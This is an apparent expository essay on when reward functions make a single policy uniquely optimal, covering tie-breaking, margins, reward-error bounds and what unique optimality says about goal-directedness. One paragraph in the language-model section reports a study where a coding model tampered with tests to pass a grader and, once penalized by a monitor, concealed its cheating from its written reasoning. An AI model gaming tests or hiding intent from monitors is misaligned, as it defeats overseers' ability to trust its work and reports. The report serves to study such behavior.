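The hyperplane argument also works here, with visits to states in place of visits to state-action pairs. Turner's proof is based on single actions. If two different visit distributions are optimal, the agent can reach some state where two optimal actions have different next-state distributions. The expected optimal value of the next state must then be the same for both actions. For a fixed policy, the visit distributions from different starting states are linearly independent, so averaging them with different weights gives different results. The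 two expected values can therefore be equal only for reward functions on a hyperplane.

By the lemma, the optimal visit distribution is unique, but more than one policy can produce it. Suppose the agent in the running example starts in state 0, which has the higher reward. The only optimal visit distribution is (2, 0), but both "go to 0" and "stay" produce it, because they are twins from that start. Redundant actions, such as the robot's humming, also allow different policies to produce the same visit distribution.

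Turner shows that at least two policies share a visit distribution when the environment is deterministic, the agent always starts in the same state and there is more than one action. Either two actions in some state are redundant, or some policy enters a loop before it has visited every state. In the second case, changing the policy's action in an unvisited state doesn't change its visit distribution.

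Defining rewards on state-action pairs solves the problem of redundant actions, because humming and silence then have separate visit counts. Unreached states remain a problem unless the agent can start in every state, as it can in the running example. If it can, almost every reward function on state-action pairs has exactly one optimal policy.

### The topological sense

Mathematicians also use "almost every" in a topological sense, which doesn't involve volume. A set is open if, for every point in it, all sufficiently close points are also in it. A set is dense if it has points arbitrarily close to every point of the space. A property is generic in the topological sense if it holds on a countable intersection of dense open sets.

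In a finite environment, the reward functions without ties are generic, meaning that they form an open and dense set. The set is open because there are only finitely many gaps between the policies' values, and a small enough change to the rewards closes none of them. It is dense because ties occur only on finitely many hyperplanes, so every reward function with a tie has tie-free ones arbitrarily close to it.

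In general, neither sense implies the other. For example, for any ε > 0, we can list the fractions between 0 and 1 and place an open interval around each, with lengths that add up to at most ε. The union of these intervals is open and dense. If we do this for ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the points that belong to every union form a set that is generic in the topological sense but has length zero, so a random number between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being in it.

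The topological sense is useful when the agent has infinitely many actions, such as every setting of a throttle. The argument from finitely many hyperplanes then fails because there are infinitely many pairs of policies. The space of reward functions may also have infinitely many dimensions, in which case it has no standard notion of volume. *Uniqueness and Stability of Optimal Policies of Finite State Markov Decision Processes* (Mathematics of Operations Research, 2007) covers decision processes with finitely many states and compact action sets, which may be infinite. It considers those for which a single optimality equation has a solution, including all weakly communicating ones. Its main theorem is that having essentially unique and stable optimal actions is a generic property within this class, in the topological sense. The theorem concerns whole decision processes, whereas the hyperplane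 argument fixes the environment and varies only the reward.

### Breaking a tie with a small bonus

A random change to the rewards breaks ties between optimal policies, but it doesn't let us choose which one stays optimal. *Uniqueness of Optimal Policies as a Generic Property* (Ortega-Gutiérrez, Montes-de-Oca and Lemus-Rodríguez, 2016) shows how to choose. It covers agents that minimize discounted costs, and allows infinitely many states and actions under some continuity conditions. The method is to pick any optimal policy and add a small cost for departing from it, equal to ε times the distance between the action taken and the policy's action. The chosen policy never incurs this cost, so its total cost stays the same. A policy that differs from it in some state incurs extra cost when the agent starts there, so that policy can't be optimal from every state.

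Despite the title, the theorem proves only that problems with a unique optimal policy are dense. A dense set can have measure zero, as the rational numbers do in the reals. Ortega-Gutiérrez and colleagues leave genericity as an open problem in their closing remarks.

*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) gives a version with rewards for finite environments. Let π be an optimal deterministic policy, possibly tied with others, and add a bonus of ε to the reward for every action π would take (ε times π's indicator reward). If the agent can start in any state, π collects the bonus at every step, while every other policy sometimes misses it. No policy did better than π before the bonus was added, so π is now the only optimal policy.

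A small bonus can break the earlier tie in the running example in favor of either policy. The rewards there are 0 for (0,0), −3 for (0,1), −2 for (1,0) and −1 for (1,1), and "go to 0" and "stay" both have value −1. If we add 0.01 to the rewards of the two actions that "stay" takes, its value becomes −0.98 and that of "go to 0" becomes −0.985. If we instead add 0.01 to the rewards of the two actions that "go to 0" takes, its value becomes −0.98 and that of "stay" becomes −0.99. Any positive bonus, however small, breaks the tie in the same way.

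Conversely, if a sequence of reward functions strictly realizes π and converges, its limit at least weakly realizes π, because each inequality V(π) > V(π′) can at worst become an equality. Together, the two statements show that if the agent can start in every state, the set of rewards that weakly realize a deterministic policy consists of the set that strictly realize it and that set's boundary. In the space of rewards on state-action pairs, each deterministic policy has a region where it is the only optimal policy, and ties occur only where regions meet. Constant rewards lie where all the regions meet, so an arbitrarily small change to a constant reward can make any deterministic policy the only optimal one.

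Batra applies this to the question of what we can learn about an environment's transition probabilities from the optimal actions for every possible reward. Rewards with ties add no information, because if we know the set of rewards that strictly realize each policy, we can recover the rewards that weakly realize it by adding the set's boundary.

### When no small change helps

The bonus depends on the action, so it can't be used when rewards depend only on the state. In the running example, "stay" and "switch" are then optimal only if r₀ = r₁. This equation defines a line, which has no interior in the plane of state-only rewards. A small change to the rewards either keeps them on this line or makes a different policy better.

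Dominated behavior is never uniquely optimal under a state-only reward. Turner proves that the set of rewards that make a visit distribution optimal always contains its own boundary, and that it consists only of its boundary exactly when the visit distribution is dominated. Turner also shows that whenever a dominated visit distribution is optimal, at least two non-dominated ones are optimal too. In the running example, these are the visit distributions of "go to 0" and "go to 1".

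Turner and colleagues prove that any non-dominated behavior is strictly optimal on a set of rewards with positive probability, as long as the distribution's support includes every reward function whose values all lie in some range [b, c]. They start with any reward that makes the behavior strictly optimal, then rescale it and add a constant until its values fit within the range. The behavior remains strictly optimal under this new reward and all sufficiently similar ones, which together have positive probability.

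The bonus can also fail when moves are random, unlike those in the running example. Batra gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, a and b, in which every transition has positive probability. From state 0, action a leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and b with probability 0.6. From state 1, a stays there with probability 0.3 and b with probability 0.5. Since b makes state 1 more likely from either state, always taking b is the only optimal policy if state 1 has the higher reward, and always taking a is the only optimal policy if state 0 does. The two policies that take a in one state and b in the other are optimal only when the rewards are equal.

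Weak and strict realizability therefore almost always agree on whether a randomly drawn state-action reward realizes a given deterministic policy. The same holds for state-only rewards, but the probability that such a reward realizes dominated behavior is zero under both definitions.

### Long-run average reward

Some problems have no discount factor, and the agent maximizes its average reward per step over an infinite future. A finite detour does not change this average. If two routes lead to the same high-reward loop, a policy has the same average whichever route it takes, even if one route gives less reward. Several policies therefore often share the highest average, even when the rewards are drawn at random.

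The optimal policy is unique again for almost every reward function if we also count short-run reward. The Bellman equations for average reward give each state a bias, which measures how much more or less than the average an agent collects in the short run when it starts from that state. A policy satisfies the equations if, in every state, its action maximizes the immediate reward plus the expected bias of the next state.

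*Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) proves that if we add independent normal noise to the rewards on state-action pairs, then with probability one exactly one policy satisfies these equations. The result assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other under a suitable policy. The proof uses hyperplanes again. If two actions are equally good in some state, then for some policy a certain linear function of the rewards must be zero. That function isn't zero for all rewards, because raising the reward of one of the two actions changes it.

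An optimal policy is provably unique if and only if the set of best actions stays the same under every sufficiently small change to the rewards. This equivalence still holds if the transition probabilities also change slightly.

Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, show what this implies for an agent that must estimate the rewards from noisy samples. In their example, one policy has an average reward of 2 and the other has 2 + θ, for some unknown θ. If θ is 0, the averages tie and the first policy is better because it collects more reward at the start, but if θ is even slightly positive, the second is better. No finite amount of noisy data can establish that θ is exactly 0, so the agent can guess the right policy but can never certify it at a chosen level of confidence.

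More generally, they prove that an algorithm that finds the right policy in the long run can also stop with such a certificate if and only if exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman equations. Part of the proof breaks ties by slightly penalizing every action the chosen policy would not take, the same idea as Batra's bonus. For average reward, this requires the policy to always end up in the same group of recurring states, wherever it starts.

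### How the rewards divide among the four policies

Since almost every reward function on state-action pairs in the running example has one optimal policy, we can ask how often each policy is optimal. Suppose we draw the four rewards independently from the same normal distribution. Adding a constant to all four doesn't change how the policies compare, so we can assume the distribution has mean zero. The vector of four rewards is then equally likely to point in any direction, and its projection onto the plane of the kite is equally likely to point in any direction within that plane.

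A corner is optimal when the projected reward points into the wedge between the perpendiculars to its two sides. The angle of this wedge is 180° minus the angle of the corner, so sharp corners are optimal for more reward directions than blunt ones. The earlier drawing of the kite leaves out two of the four coordinates, which distorts the corner angles, so we have to calculate the angles from the full visit counts.

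The side from "stay" to "go to 0" is (0.5, 0, 0.5, −1), and the side from "stay" to "go to 1" is (−1, 0.5, 0, 0.5). Both have squared length 1.5, and their dot product is −1. The cosine of the corner's angle is −2/3, so the angle is 131.8° and the wedge is 48.2°. Dividing the wedge by 360° gives "stay" a share of 13.4%. The other shares are calculated the same way.

| Policy | Angle of its corner | Share of rewards (γ = 0.5) | Share of rewards (γ = 0.9) |
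|---|---|---|---|
| "stay" | 131.8° | 13.4% | 2.4% |
| "switch" | 73.4° | 29.6% | 30.4% |
| "go to 0" | 77.4° | 28.5% | 33.6% |
| "go to 1" | 77.4° | 28.5% | 33.6% |

"Stay" is optimal so rarely because the rewards for staying must be high and also so similar in the two states that moving once to the better state is never worth it. A more patient agent gains more from such a move, so the share of "stay" falls to 2.4% when γ is 0.9. At γ = 0, the kite is a square and each policy has a share of one quarter.

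A distribution other than the normal would usually give different percentages. If the rewards depend only on the state and we draw the two values independently from the same continuous distribution, "go to 0" and "go to 1" are each the only optimal policy half of the time, and "stay" and "switch" never are.

Each deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal if we instead fix the reward and draw the environment at random. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) show this in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* for any state reward that isn't constant, with all the transition probabilities drawn uniformly. Almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy, so each of the kⁿ deterministic policies is optimal with probability 1/kⁿ. The proof takes two policies and, in each state where they choose different actions, swaps the transition probabilities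 of those actions. This swap preserves volume and turns every environment where the first policy is optimal into one where the second is optimal.

Learning which policy is optimal therefore provides n log₂ k bits about the environment, or 2 bits with two states and two actions. The swap is not possible when the environment is fixed, so the shares of reward functions need not be equal.

### Rewards that people design

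A statement about almost every reward function may not apply to the ones that people write. Designers tend to use a few whole numbers, give most states a reward of zero, and treat similar states alike. Such rewards are much more likely to lie on one of the hyperplanes than rewards drawn from a normal distribution.

Suppose each of the four rewards in the running example must be 0 or 1. Of the 16 possible reward functions, 6 have more than one optimal deterministic policy. Two of these are constant, and the other four each give 0 to one state-action pair and 1 to the rest, which leaves two policies tied at the maximum value of 2. Among the 10 reward functions with a single optimal policy, "stay" is optimal under one and each of the other policies is optimal under three.

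Restricting the rewards to 0 and 1 can also change which behavior is more likely to be optimal. In an example from Turner's thesis with three possible behaviors, one is optimal with probability 10/24 when the rewards are randomly 0 or 1, and with probability (3 − γ)/6 when they are uniform between 0 and 1. These probabilities are equal at γ = 0.5, but at γ = 0.9 the probability is about 42% with 0-or-1 rewards and 35% with uniform rewards.

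A sensible reward can easily produce ties. For example, an agent starts in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and can move up, down, left or right. The only reward is in the bottom right corner, where the task ends. Every shortest path consists of two moves right and two moves down, in any of six orders. All six paths reach the reward after four moves, so they have the same value for every discount factor above zero. They remain tied if each move carries a small penalty, which is a common way to discourage delay.

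There are even more optimal policies than paths, because a policy specifies an action in every cell. Moving right and moving down are equally good in the four cells outside the bottom row and right column. Every other cell except the goal has one best move, so there are 2⁴ = 16 optimal deterministic policies.

If we add a tiny random reward to each cell, one of the six paths almost certainly becomes the only optimal one. But the new reward doesn't describe the task any better. The designer wanted the agent to reach the corner quickly and didn't care which route it took, so the tie was correct.

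### Tasks that need ties

The same conflict arises for every acceptable set whose members have different visit counts. Strict realization requires the policies in such a set to have equal values, so the reward functions that realize it all lie on a hyperplane. In the running example, nine sets are strictly realizable. Almost every reward function realizes one of the four sets that contain a single policy, and the reward functions that realize the other five together have measure zero.

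The reward function with values 0, −3, −2 and −1 strictly realizes the pair "go to 0" and "stay", which tie at −1, while "go to 1" gets −3 and "switch" gets −5. If we change the reward for (1,0) from −2 to −1.999, "go to 0" gets −0.9995 and "stay" still gets −1, so the new reward function strictly realizes "go to 0" alone. An estimate of the original reward function from noisy data would almost certainly contain an error that breaks the tie, and would make only one policy optimal when Alice had accepted two.

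Range realization avoids this problem because it doesn't require a tie. After the change, "go to 0" and "stay" are both still much better than the other two policies, so the reward still range-realizes the pair. For a finite set of policies, range realization only requires finitely many strict inequalities to hold, and they all still hold after a small enough change to the rewards.

In the example, the visit counts of any policy add up to 2, so changing each reward by at most δ changes each policy's value by at most 2δ. The gap in value between the worse acceptable policy and the better unacceptable one starts at 2 and can shrink by at most 4δ. The reward therefore still range-realizes the pair if δ is less than 0.5, whereas strict realization can fail at any δ above zero.

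## How large the lead of the best policy is

A reward function that strictly realizes a single policy still does so if the errors in its rewards are small enough. How large these errors can be depends on the margin, which is the policy's lead over the best other deterministic policy.

Strict realization only requires the best policy's lead to be positive, so it still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that Ng and Russell complained about this. Scaling all the rewards down shrinks the lead but doesn't change what a perfect maximizer does, so the size of a lead means little unless we know the scale of the rewards.

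### Fixing the range

The linear program for finding a reward function needs a fixed reward range for the same reason. Without one, its slack ε has no maximum if the task is realizable.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) note that the rewards in Ng and Russell's program also need a limit, and add the constraint R(s) ≤ Rmax. Taken literally, this sets only an upper limit, and the rewards need a lower limit too. With state-only rewards in the running example, "go to 0" leads "stay" by half of r₀ − r₁, so we can keep r₀ at 0 and make the lead as large as we like by lowering r₁.

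Ng and Russell's penalty for large rewards doesn't set the scale either. According to The Gradient, it is a multiple λ of the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which favors rewards that are zero in most states. Doubling every reward doubles both the gap and the penalty. If the gap is larger than the penalty, the program wants ever larger rewards, and if the penalty is always larger, the best choice is zero. For "go to 0", the two entries of Ng and Russell's inequality are both r₀ − r₁, so the program maximizes

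2(r₀ − r₁) − λ(|r₀| + |r₁|).

With rewards between −1 and 1, the solution is r₀ = 1 and r₁ = −1 when λ is below 2, and r₀ = r₁ = 0 when λ is above 2.

From here on, rewards lie between 0 and 1. Only the width of this range matters, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the lead. Potential shaping doesn't change the lead either, but it can change the width. If we add the earlier shaping reward to the indicator reward for "stay", the four rewards become 0, −3, 3 and 2. "Stay" still leads by 0.5, but the rewards now span 6 units, and scaling them to a range of 1 cuts the lead to about 0.08. A small margin may therefore be due only to the form of the reward function. The largest margin that any reward function in the range can give a policy doesn't depend on that form.

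### The largest margins in the running example

For each of the four deterministic policies, the indicator reward achieves the largest possible margin.

| Favored policy | Its value | Values of the others | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stay" | 2 | "go to 0" 1.5, "go to 1" 1.5, "switch" 0 | 0.5 |
| "go to 0" | 2 | "stay" 1, "switch" 1, "go to 1" 0 | 1 |
| "go to 1" | 2 | "stay" 1, "switch" 1, "go to 0" 0 | 1 |
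| "switch" | 2 | "go to 0" 0.5, "go to 1" 0.5, "stay" 0 | 1.5 |

No other reward function does better, because 2 · V("go to 0") + 2 · V("go to 1") = 3 · V("stay") + V("switch"). With rewards between 0 and 1, every value is between 0 and 2, so no policy's value can exceed another's by more than 2.

- For "stay", the equation says that twice the sum of its leads over "go to 0" and "go to 1" equals its lead over "switch". The two leads therefore add up to at most 1, and the smaller is at most 0.5.
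- For "switch", twice the sum of its leads over "go to 0" and "go to 1" equals three times its lead over "stay". These two leads add up to at most 3, so the smaller is at most 1.5.
- For "go to 0", three times its lead over "stay" plus its lead over "switch" equals twice its lead over "go to 1", which is at most 4. At least one of the leads over "stay" and "switch" is therefore at most 1. The same argument works for "go to 1".

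"Stay" is the hardest to separate from its closest rivals because they rarely act differently. An agent that follows "go to 0" departs from "stay" only on the first step, and only if it starts in state 1. After that it is in state 0, where both policies take the same action. Half of the time, therefore, it misses a single reward of 1. "Switch" is the easiest to separate because a wrong action keeps the agent in the same state, where it repeats the mistake.

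The difference grows with the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, the visit counts add up to 10 instead of 2, and the largest margins are 0.5 for "stay", 5 for "go to 0" and "go to 1", and 9.5 for "switch". The margin for "stay" doesn't grow because a mistake on the first step lowers the return by the same amount at any discount factor.

State-only rewards give smaller margins. At γ = 0.5, "go to 0" and "go to 1" can lead by at most 0.5. No state-only reward makes "stay" or "switch" uniquely optimal, so neither can have a lead.

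### How much error a margin absorbs

Suppose π\* has margin m, so every other deterministic policy has a value of at most V(π\*) − m. If we misjudge the value of every policy by less than m/2, we still pick π\*, because our estimate for π\* is above V(π\*) − m/2 and our estimates for the others are below it. The m/2 limit can't be any higher, because underrating π\* by m/2 and overrating the next-best deterministic policy by m/2 would produce a tie.

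This works for any source of error. If the error comes from the rewards, and no reward is off by more than δ, then no value is off by more than δ/(1 − γ), because a policy's visit counts add up to 1/(1 − γ). So π\* remains the only optimal policy if

δ < m(1 − γ)/2.

The table applies this bound to the largest margins.

| Policy | Safe reward error, γ = 0.5 | Safe reward error, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
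| "stay" | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| "go to 0", "go to 1" | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "switch" | 0.375 | 0.475 |

At γ = 0.9, errors of more than 2.5% of the range are already too large for the bound to protect "stay".

The bound is conservative because it ignores the visit counts that two policies share. At γ = 0.5, the visit counts of "stay" minus those of "go to 0" are (−0.5, 0, −0.5, 1), so an error of δ in each reward changes the lead by at most 2δ rather than 4δ. Under its indicator reward, "stay" remains the best policy for errors up to 0.25. For any reward function with values between 0 and 1, errors of up to 0.5 could make every reward 0.5 and eliminate the best policy's lead.

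A margin of m also limits how much a near-optimal policy can differ from π\*. If a learner ends with a deterministic policy whose value is less than m below the highest, that policy must be π\*. If it ends with a stochastic policy, we can write the policy's visit counts as a weighted average of those of deterministic policies. Every deterministic policy other than π\* has a value at least m below the highest, so if the stochastic policy falls short by ε, π\* has a weight of at least 1 − ε/m. For example, with a margin of 0.5 and a shortfall of 0.05, π\* has at least 90% of the weight.

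### Jumps at a tie

When the margin is zero, even an arbitrarily small reward error can change which policies are optimal. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) examines where the optimal policy is continuous as a function of the reward. The optimal Q-values, Q\*, are always continuous in the reward, since by a standard result a reward error of δ changes them by at most δ/(1 − γ). The optimal policy is also continuous at a given reward function if every state has a single optimal action under that function and all those near it. In a finite environment, a small enough change in the reward then leaves the policy unchanged.

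At a tie between finitely many actions, any rule for picking a deterministic optimal policy is discontinuous. Xu's proof changes the Q-values first and then works out which reward produces them. It adds ε to the Q-value of one tied action, then sets

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (expected highest Q-value in the next state).

The rewards move by at most (1 + γ)ε, and the chosen action is now strictly better than those it tied with.

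Under the rewards 0, −3, −2 and −1, this method can break the tie between "go to 0" and "stay" in favor of either policy, as the small bonus did earlier. In state 1, both actions have a Q-value of −2. Raising the Q-value of action 0 to −1.9, for example, gives the rewards 0, −3.05, −1.9 and −1.05, which make only "go to 0" optimal. Choosing evenly among the tied actions doesn't help, because the probabilities still jump from one half each to 0 and 1 when the tie breaks.

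A small error in the rewards can abruptly change which policy looks best, but little reward is lost as a result. If no reward is off by more than δ, the policy that looks best is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) worse than the true optimum. The sudden change in behavior matters only to someone who cares about more than the reward function measures. Xu argues that this is usually the case with language models, because people read the text itself, and the reward only imperfectly captures what they want from it.

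### What this implies for language models

Xu models text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, up to a maximum length, and an action adds the next token (a word or part of one). The sets of states and actions are finite, so the theorems' continuity conditions hold automatically. When several reward models score different kinds of prompts, Xu combines them into a weighted average. The weights may depend on the text but not on the rewards.

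Whether the theorems on jumps apply then depends on how common ties are. Xu argues that they are very common when the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, since every line of reasoning that reaches the answer earns the same. This is not quite true in Xu's model, where a discount factor below 1 makes later rewards worth less, so correct answers tie only if they are the same length. Learned reward models give finely graded scores and should rarely produce exact ties. Near ties may still be common, but the theorems on jumps don't include a threshold for how near a tie must be. Setting one requires a margin and an estimate of the error.

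The theorems also describe policies that are exactly optimal, but real training stops before reaching one. Xu acknowledges that the analysis leaves out the noise of training algorithms.

Most of the evidence from language models illustrates the theory rather than testing it. In one experiment that Xu reviews, OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether the tests passed, and the rate at which the model tried to tamper with the tests rose to nearly 80%. In a follow-up, the developers also penalized reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating. The model then solved more tasks honestly, but when it did cheat, its written reasoning no longer revealed it. Xu interprets this as a jump from one strategy to another, but concedes that the size of the change in reward is unknown. A large change can replace the optimal policy even when that policy leads by a wide margin,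 so the experiment doesn't show that a tie was involved.

Another example is a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.0003 for each token above or below a requested length. For small deviations, the length penalty is the tie-breaker Xu describes, but it exceeds the reward for a correct answer when the length is off by more than 3,333 tokens.

In an experiment that comes closer to a test, Xu trained two versions of a model based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model that handles text and images, with the same data and three reward models. Slightly modifying the safety reward model led to large differences on safety and human-values benchmarks. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also made a large difference. But these comparisons are between single trained models, and Xu notes that training noise alone makes runs differ.

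An entropy bonus removes the jumps. Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than δ, the probability of any set of actions in any state changes by at most δ/(2α(1 − γ)), where α is the weight of the bonus. If two actions tie and one of them gains an advantage of 0.01 in Q-value, including bonuses, its probability rises from 50% to 52.5% with α = 0.1. With α = 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99%, so with a small bonus the change is continuous but very steep. A larger bonus makes the policy steadier but also makes it choose worse actions more often.

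### Ties that don't matter

A tie between optimal actions makes it hard to predict which one an algorithm will choose, but it needn't slow the algorithm in finding one. *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (Lee, 2026) shows this for value iteration, a standard algorithm that uses a model of the environment. Value iteration starts with initial estimates of all the Q-values and repeatedly replaces each with the immediate reward plus γ times the expected highest Q-value in the next state. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The question is when the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate in each state, becomes optimal.

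For each state where some action isn't optimal, Lee measures the gap in value between the optimal actions and the best of the others. Let Δ be the smallest of these gaps. If every estimate is less than Δ/2 from the true Q-value, the greedy policy is optimal. Adding the same constant to every estimate doesn't affect this, because it doesn't change how actions compare. Once the estimates are this close, each round brings them closer, so the greedy policy stays optimal.

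In the example with the tie, both actions are optimal in state 1, so Δ depends only on state 0. The Q-values there are 0 and −4, so Δ is 4. As long as the estimates are off by less than 2, the greedy policy is either "go to 0" or "stay". It may switch between the two from round to round, but both are optimal.

Ignoring constants can also greatly reduce the number of rounds the guarantee requires. Lee gives an example with three states, two actions, γ = 0.95 and Δ ≈ 0.40, where the true Q-values run from 17.2 to 18.5. If the algorithm starts from zero, the initial error is 18.5, and the usual argument guarantees an error below 0.2 only after 89 rounds. Most of that error is a constant, and subtracting the best constant leaves 0.64. This remainder also shrinks faster, because 40% of the probability goes to the same next states whatever the current state and action, and so contributes only a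 constant to the next error. The remainder is therefore multiplied by at most 0.95 · 0.6 = 0.57 each round, and three rounds are enough.

The running example has no such speed-up in the guaranteed rate. Lee proves that the rate is no better than γ if some deterministic policy divides the environment into parts that the agent never moves between, as "stay" does, or makes the agent cycle with a fixed period, as "switch" does.

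Lee's gap, Δ, compares actions in one state, while the margin compares whole policies. Under any of the four indicator reward functions, taking the wrong action once lowers the return by exactly 1, so Δ is 1. The margins range from 0.5 to 1.5 because some competing policies repeat their wrong actions more often than others. Starting from zero, value iteration finds both "stay" and "switch" after one round under their respective indicator rewards, although the margin for "switch" is three times as large.

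## What unique optimality adds to the claim that a system has a goal

An observer can use a reward function to describe a system that someone else built, or one that evolved. We might watch a mouse, a thermostat or a program and say that it has a goal if its behavior maximizes some reward function. This definition leads to a short argument:

1. A system has a goal if its behavior maximizes some reward function.
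2. Every behavior maximizes some reward function.
3. So every system has a goal.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and a constant reward is enough to prove the second premise. The first premise has to change if the claim "this system has a goal" is to be informative about the system. We can call this the triviality objection.

### The debate about coherence

The objection is best known from a debate about advanced AI. According to coherence arguments, an agent does worse by its own standards unless its choices maximize the expected value of some utility function, a function that assigns a number to each outcome. Some people concluded that very capable AI systems will pursue goals. Rohin Shah disputed this in 2018. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to the premises that any behavior maximizes some utility function and that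 not all behavior is goal-directed. It follows that maximizing some utility function doesn't make a behavior goal-directed. Shah reverses the triviality objection by assuming that some systems have no goal and rejecting the definition on that basis.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains why Shah's first premise holds. Whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates its actual history above every other.

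The dispute over what counts as a "goal" also affects arguments about whether goal-directed systems are dangerous. Grace (2021), explaining Shah's argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, notes that not every behavior is a grave danger to humanity. A concept of goal-directedness that fits every behavior therefore can't imply danger.

The replies to Shah mostly accept the logic. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) finds Shah broadly correct but the issue more complex, although its author later lost confidence in the two definitions it uses. Grace argues that coherence arguments still imply a force that pushes agents toward goal-directed behavior. That claim is about how agents tend to change, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular behavior has a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed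 behavior* calls the argument technically sound, but adds that a goal should make the behavior shorter to describe. A utility function that fits every twitch of a randomly twitching robot is no shorter than a list of the twitches.

### Requiring a unique maximum

Suppose we change the first premise to say that a system has a goal if its behavior *uniquely* maximizes some reward function. This rules out constant rewards and less obvious trivial rewards, such as those from potential shaping.

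But the indicator reward, which the agent receives for doing what a given policy would do, makes that policy uniquely optimal if it is deterministic and has no twin. The utility function that AI Impacts describes likewise makes one history uniquely optimal by rating it above all others. The usual form of the objection therefore doesn't depend on ties, so excluding them doesn't answer it.

Requiring unique optimality excludes random behavior, because no Markov reward function makes a stochastic policy uniquely optimal. Oddly, this means that a robot that twitches at random has no goal, but one that replays a recording of the same twitches does, as long as its state includes a clock. It also means that someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability to avoid losing has no goal.

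The idea that a goal should shorten the description handles the recording better. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes a definition by Vanessa Kosoy that makes this idea precise. Slightly simplified, the definition takes the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the observed policy on a given utility function, then subtracts the length of that function's description. The policy's score is the largest such difference over all utility functions.

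Under a constant utility, every program does equally well, so the shortest one is tiny and the score is at most about zero. Under the indicator reward, only the observed policy does well enough, but the description of the reward already contains the policy, so the score is again about zero. A chess program would score much higher, because the rules for winning are short and a program that wins is long. The drawback, as Xu and Rivera point out, is that computing the score requires searching all utility functions and all universal Turing machines.

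### Rewards on states only

A simpler way to exclude the indicator reward is to require that rewards depend only on the state. In the running example, "stay" and "switch" are then optimal only under a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal, so neither is ever uniquely optimal. "Go to 0" and "go to 1" are each still uniquely optimal for some reward. This division seems sensible, since only "go to 0" and "go to 1" bring the agent to a particular state. It depends on requiring both unique optimality and state-only rewards. If we allow ties, the constant reward gives all four policies a goal, and if we allow rewards for actions, each policy is uniquely optimal for its own indicator reward.

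Besides giving a convenient result, the restriction fits Grace's description of goal-directed behavior as consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. An outcome is something that an agent's actions bring about, so a reward for pressing a particular button, whatever the button does, isn't a reward for an outcome. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) note that any measure of goal-directedness must avoid the trivial result that every policy maximizes a utility function tailored to it. Their measure avoids this by letting the observer leave the system's actions out of the utility function.

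However, whether the system counts as having a goal then depends on what the observer includes in the state. A night guard who walks back and forth between two rooms follows "switch". The guard has an obvious purpose, but no state-only reward expresses it unless the state records when the guard last visited each room. Conversely, if the state records the agent's previous state and action, a state-only reward can reproduce the indicator reward one step late by rewarding the agent for having taken the right action.

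Language models are an extreme case. If the state is the text so far, it contains every action the model has taken, so any deterministic way of writing is uniquely optimal under a reward for the texts it would produce. MacDermott and colleagues accordingly say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own output would not be very insightful.

So the restriction is principled, but applying it requires choosing which variables to describe the system with, and the system's behavior doesn't determine that choice. An observer can at least choose the variables before looking at the behavior, so that the description can't be tailored to what the system does. MacDermott and colleagues suggest reading the result only as the evidence of a goal that the chosen variables provide. The guard's behavior provides no evidence of a goal about which room to be in, though it may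 still provide evidence of a different goal.

### Stones and shortest routes

Unique optimality also gives the wrong answer in two cases that don't involve the indicator reward. One comes from *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), which describes a maze containing cheese and a stone in place of a mouse. The stone can't move, so it has only one available behavior, and every reward function, even a constant one, makes that behavior uniquely optimal. By the amended definition, the stone has both the goal of reaching the cheese and the goal of avoiding it.

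In the three-by-three grid from before, the only reward is in the opposite corner and all six shortest routes are optimal. A delivery robot that always takes the same one of these routes has an obvious goal. A small bonus for the cells on that route would make it uniquely optimal, but would also imply a preference that the robot may not have. If the robot instead tosses a coin whenever two moves are equally good, no reward function makes its policy uniquely optimal.

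A condition weaker than unique optimality gives the right answer in both cases. Under this condition, a system has a goal if some reward function makes its behavior optimal and at least one other available behavior worse. Many policies can then be optimal, as long as not all of them are. The stone fails the condition because it has no other available behavior. The robot meets it with or without the coin. "Stay" and "switch" still fail it under state-only rewards.

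In larger environments, some behavior has a goal under this condition even though it can't be uniquely optimal. Suppose an agent can move freely between three rooms or stay where it is, and it alternates between the first two. As with two states, no state-only reward makes alternating uniquely optimal. But if the first two rooms have reward 1 and the third has reward 0, alternating is optimal and entering the third room is not. It seems right to say that the agent avoids the third room and has no preference between the other two.

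The condition is very weak if the reward can depend on actions. A policy that chooses actions at random, except that it never takes one particular action in one particular state, meets the condition because a reward can penalize just that action. In the running example, every policy meets it except those in the interior of the kite. How much a reward function rules out seems to be what matters, and that is a matter of degree.

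### Many goals behind one policy

Even when a policy is uniquely optimal under some reward function, we can't tell which reward function the system has. In the running example with state-only rewards, "go to 0" is uniquely optimal whenever state 0 has the higher reward. One agent might get 2 per step in state 0 and 1 in state 1, while another gets −1 and −2. They behave identically, and "go to 0" has the same lead over the other policies in both cases. If a third state with a reward of 0 becomes reachable, the first agent still goes to state 0, but the second goes to the new state because its rewards in the other two are negative.

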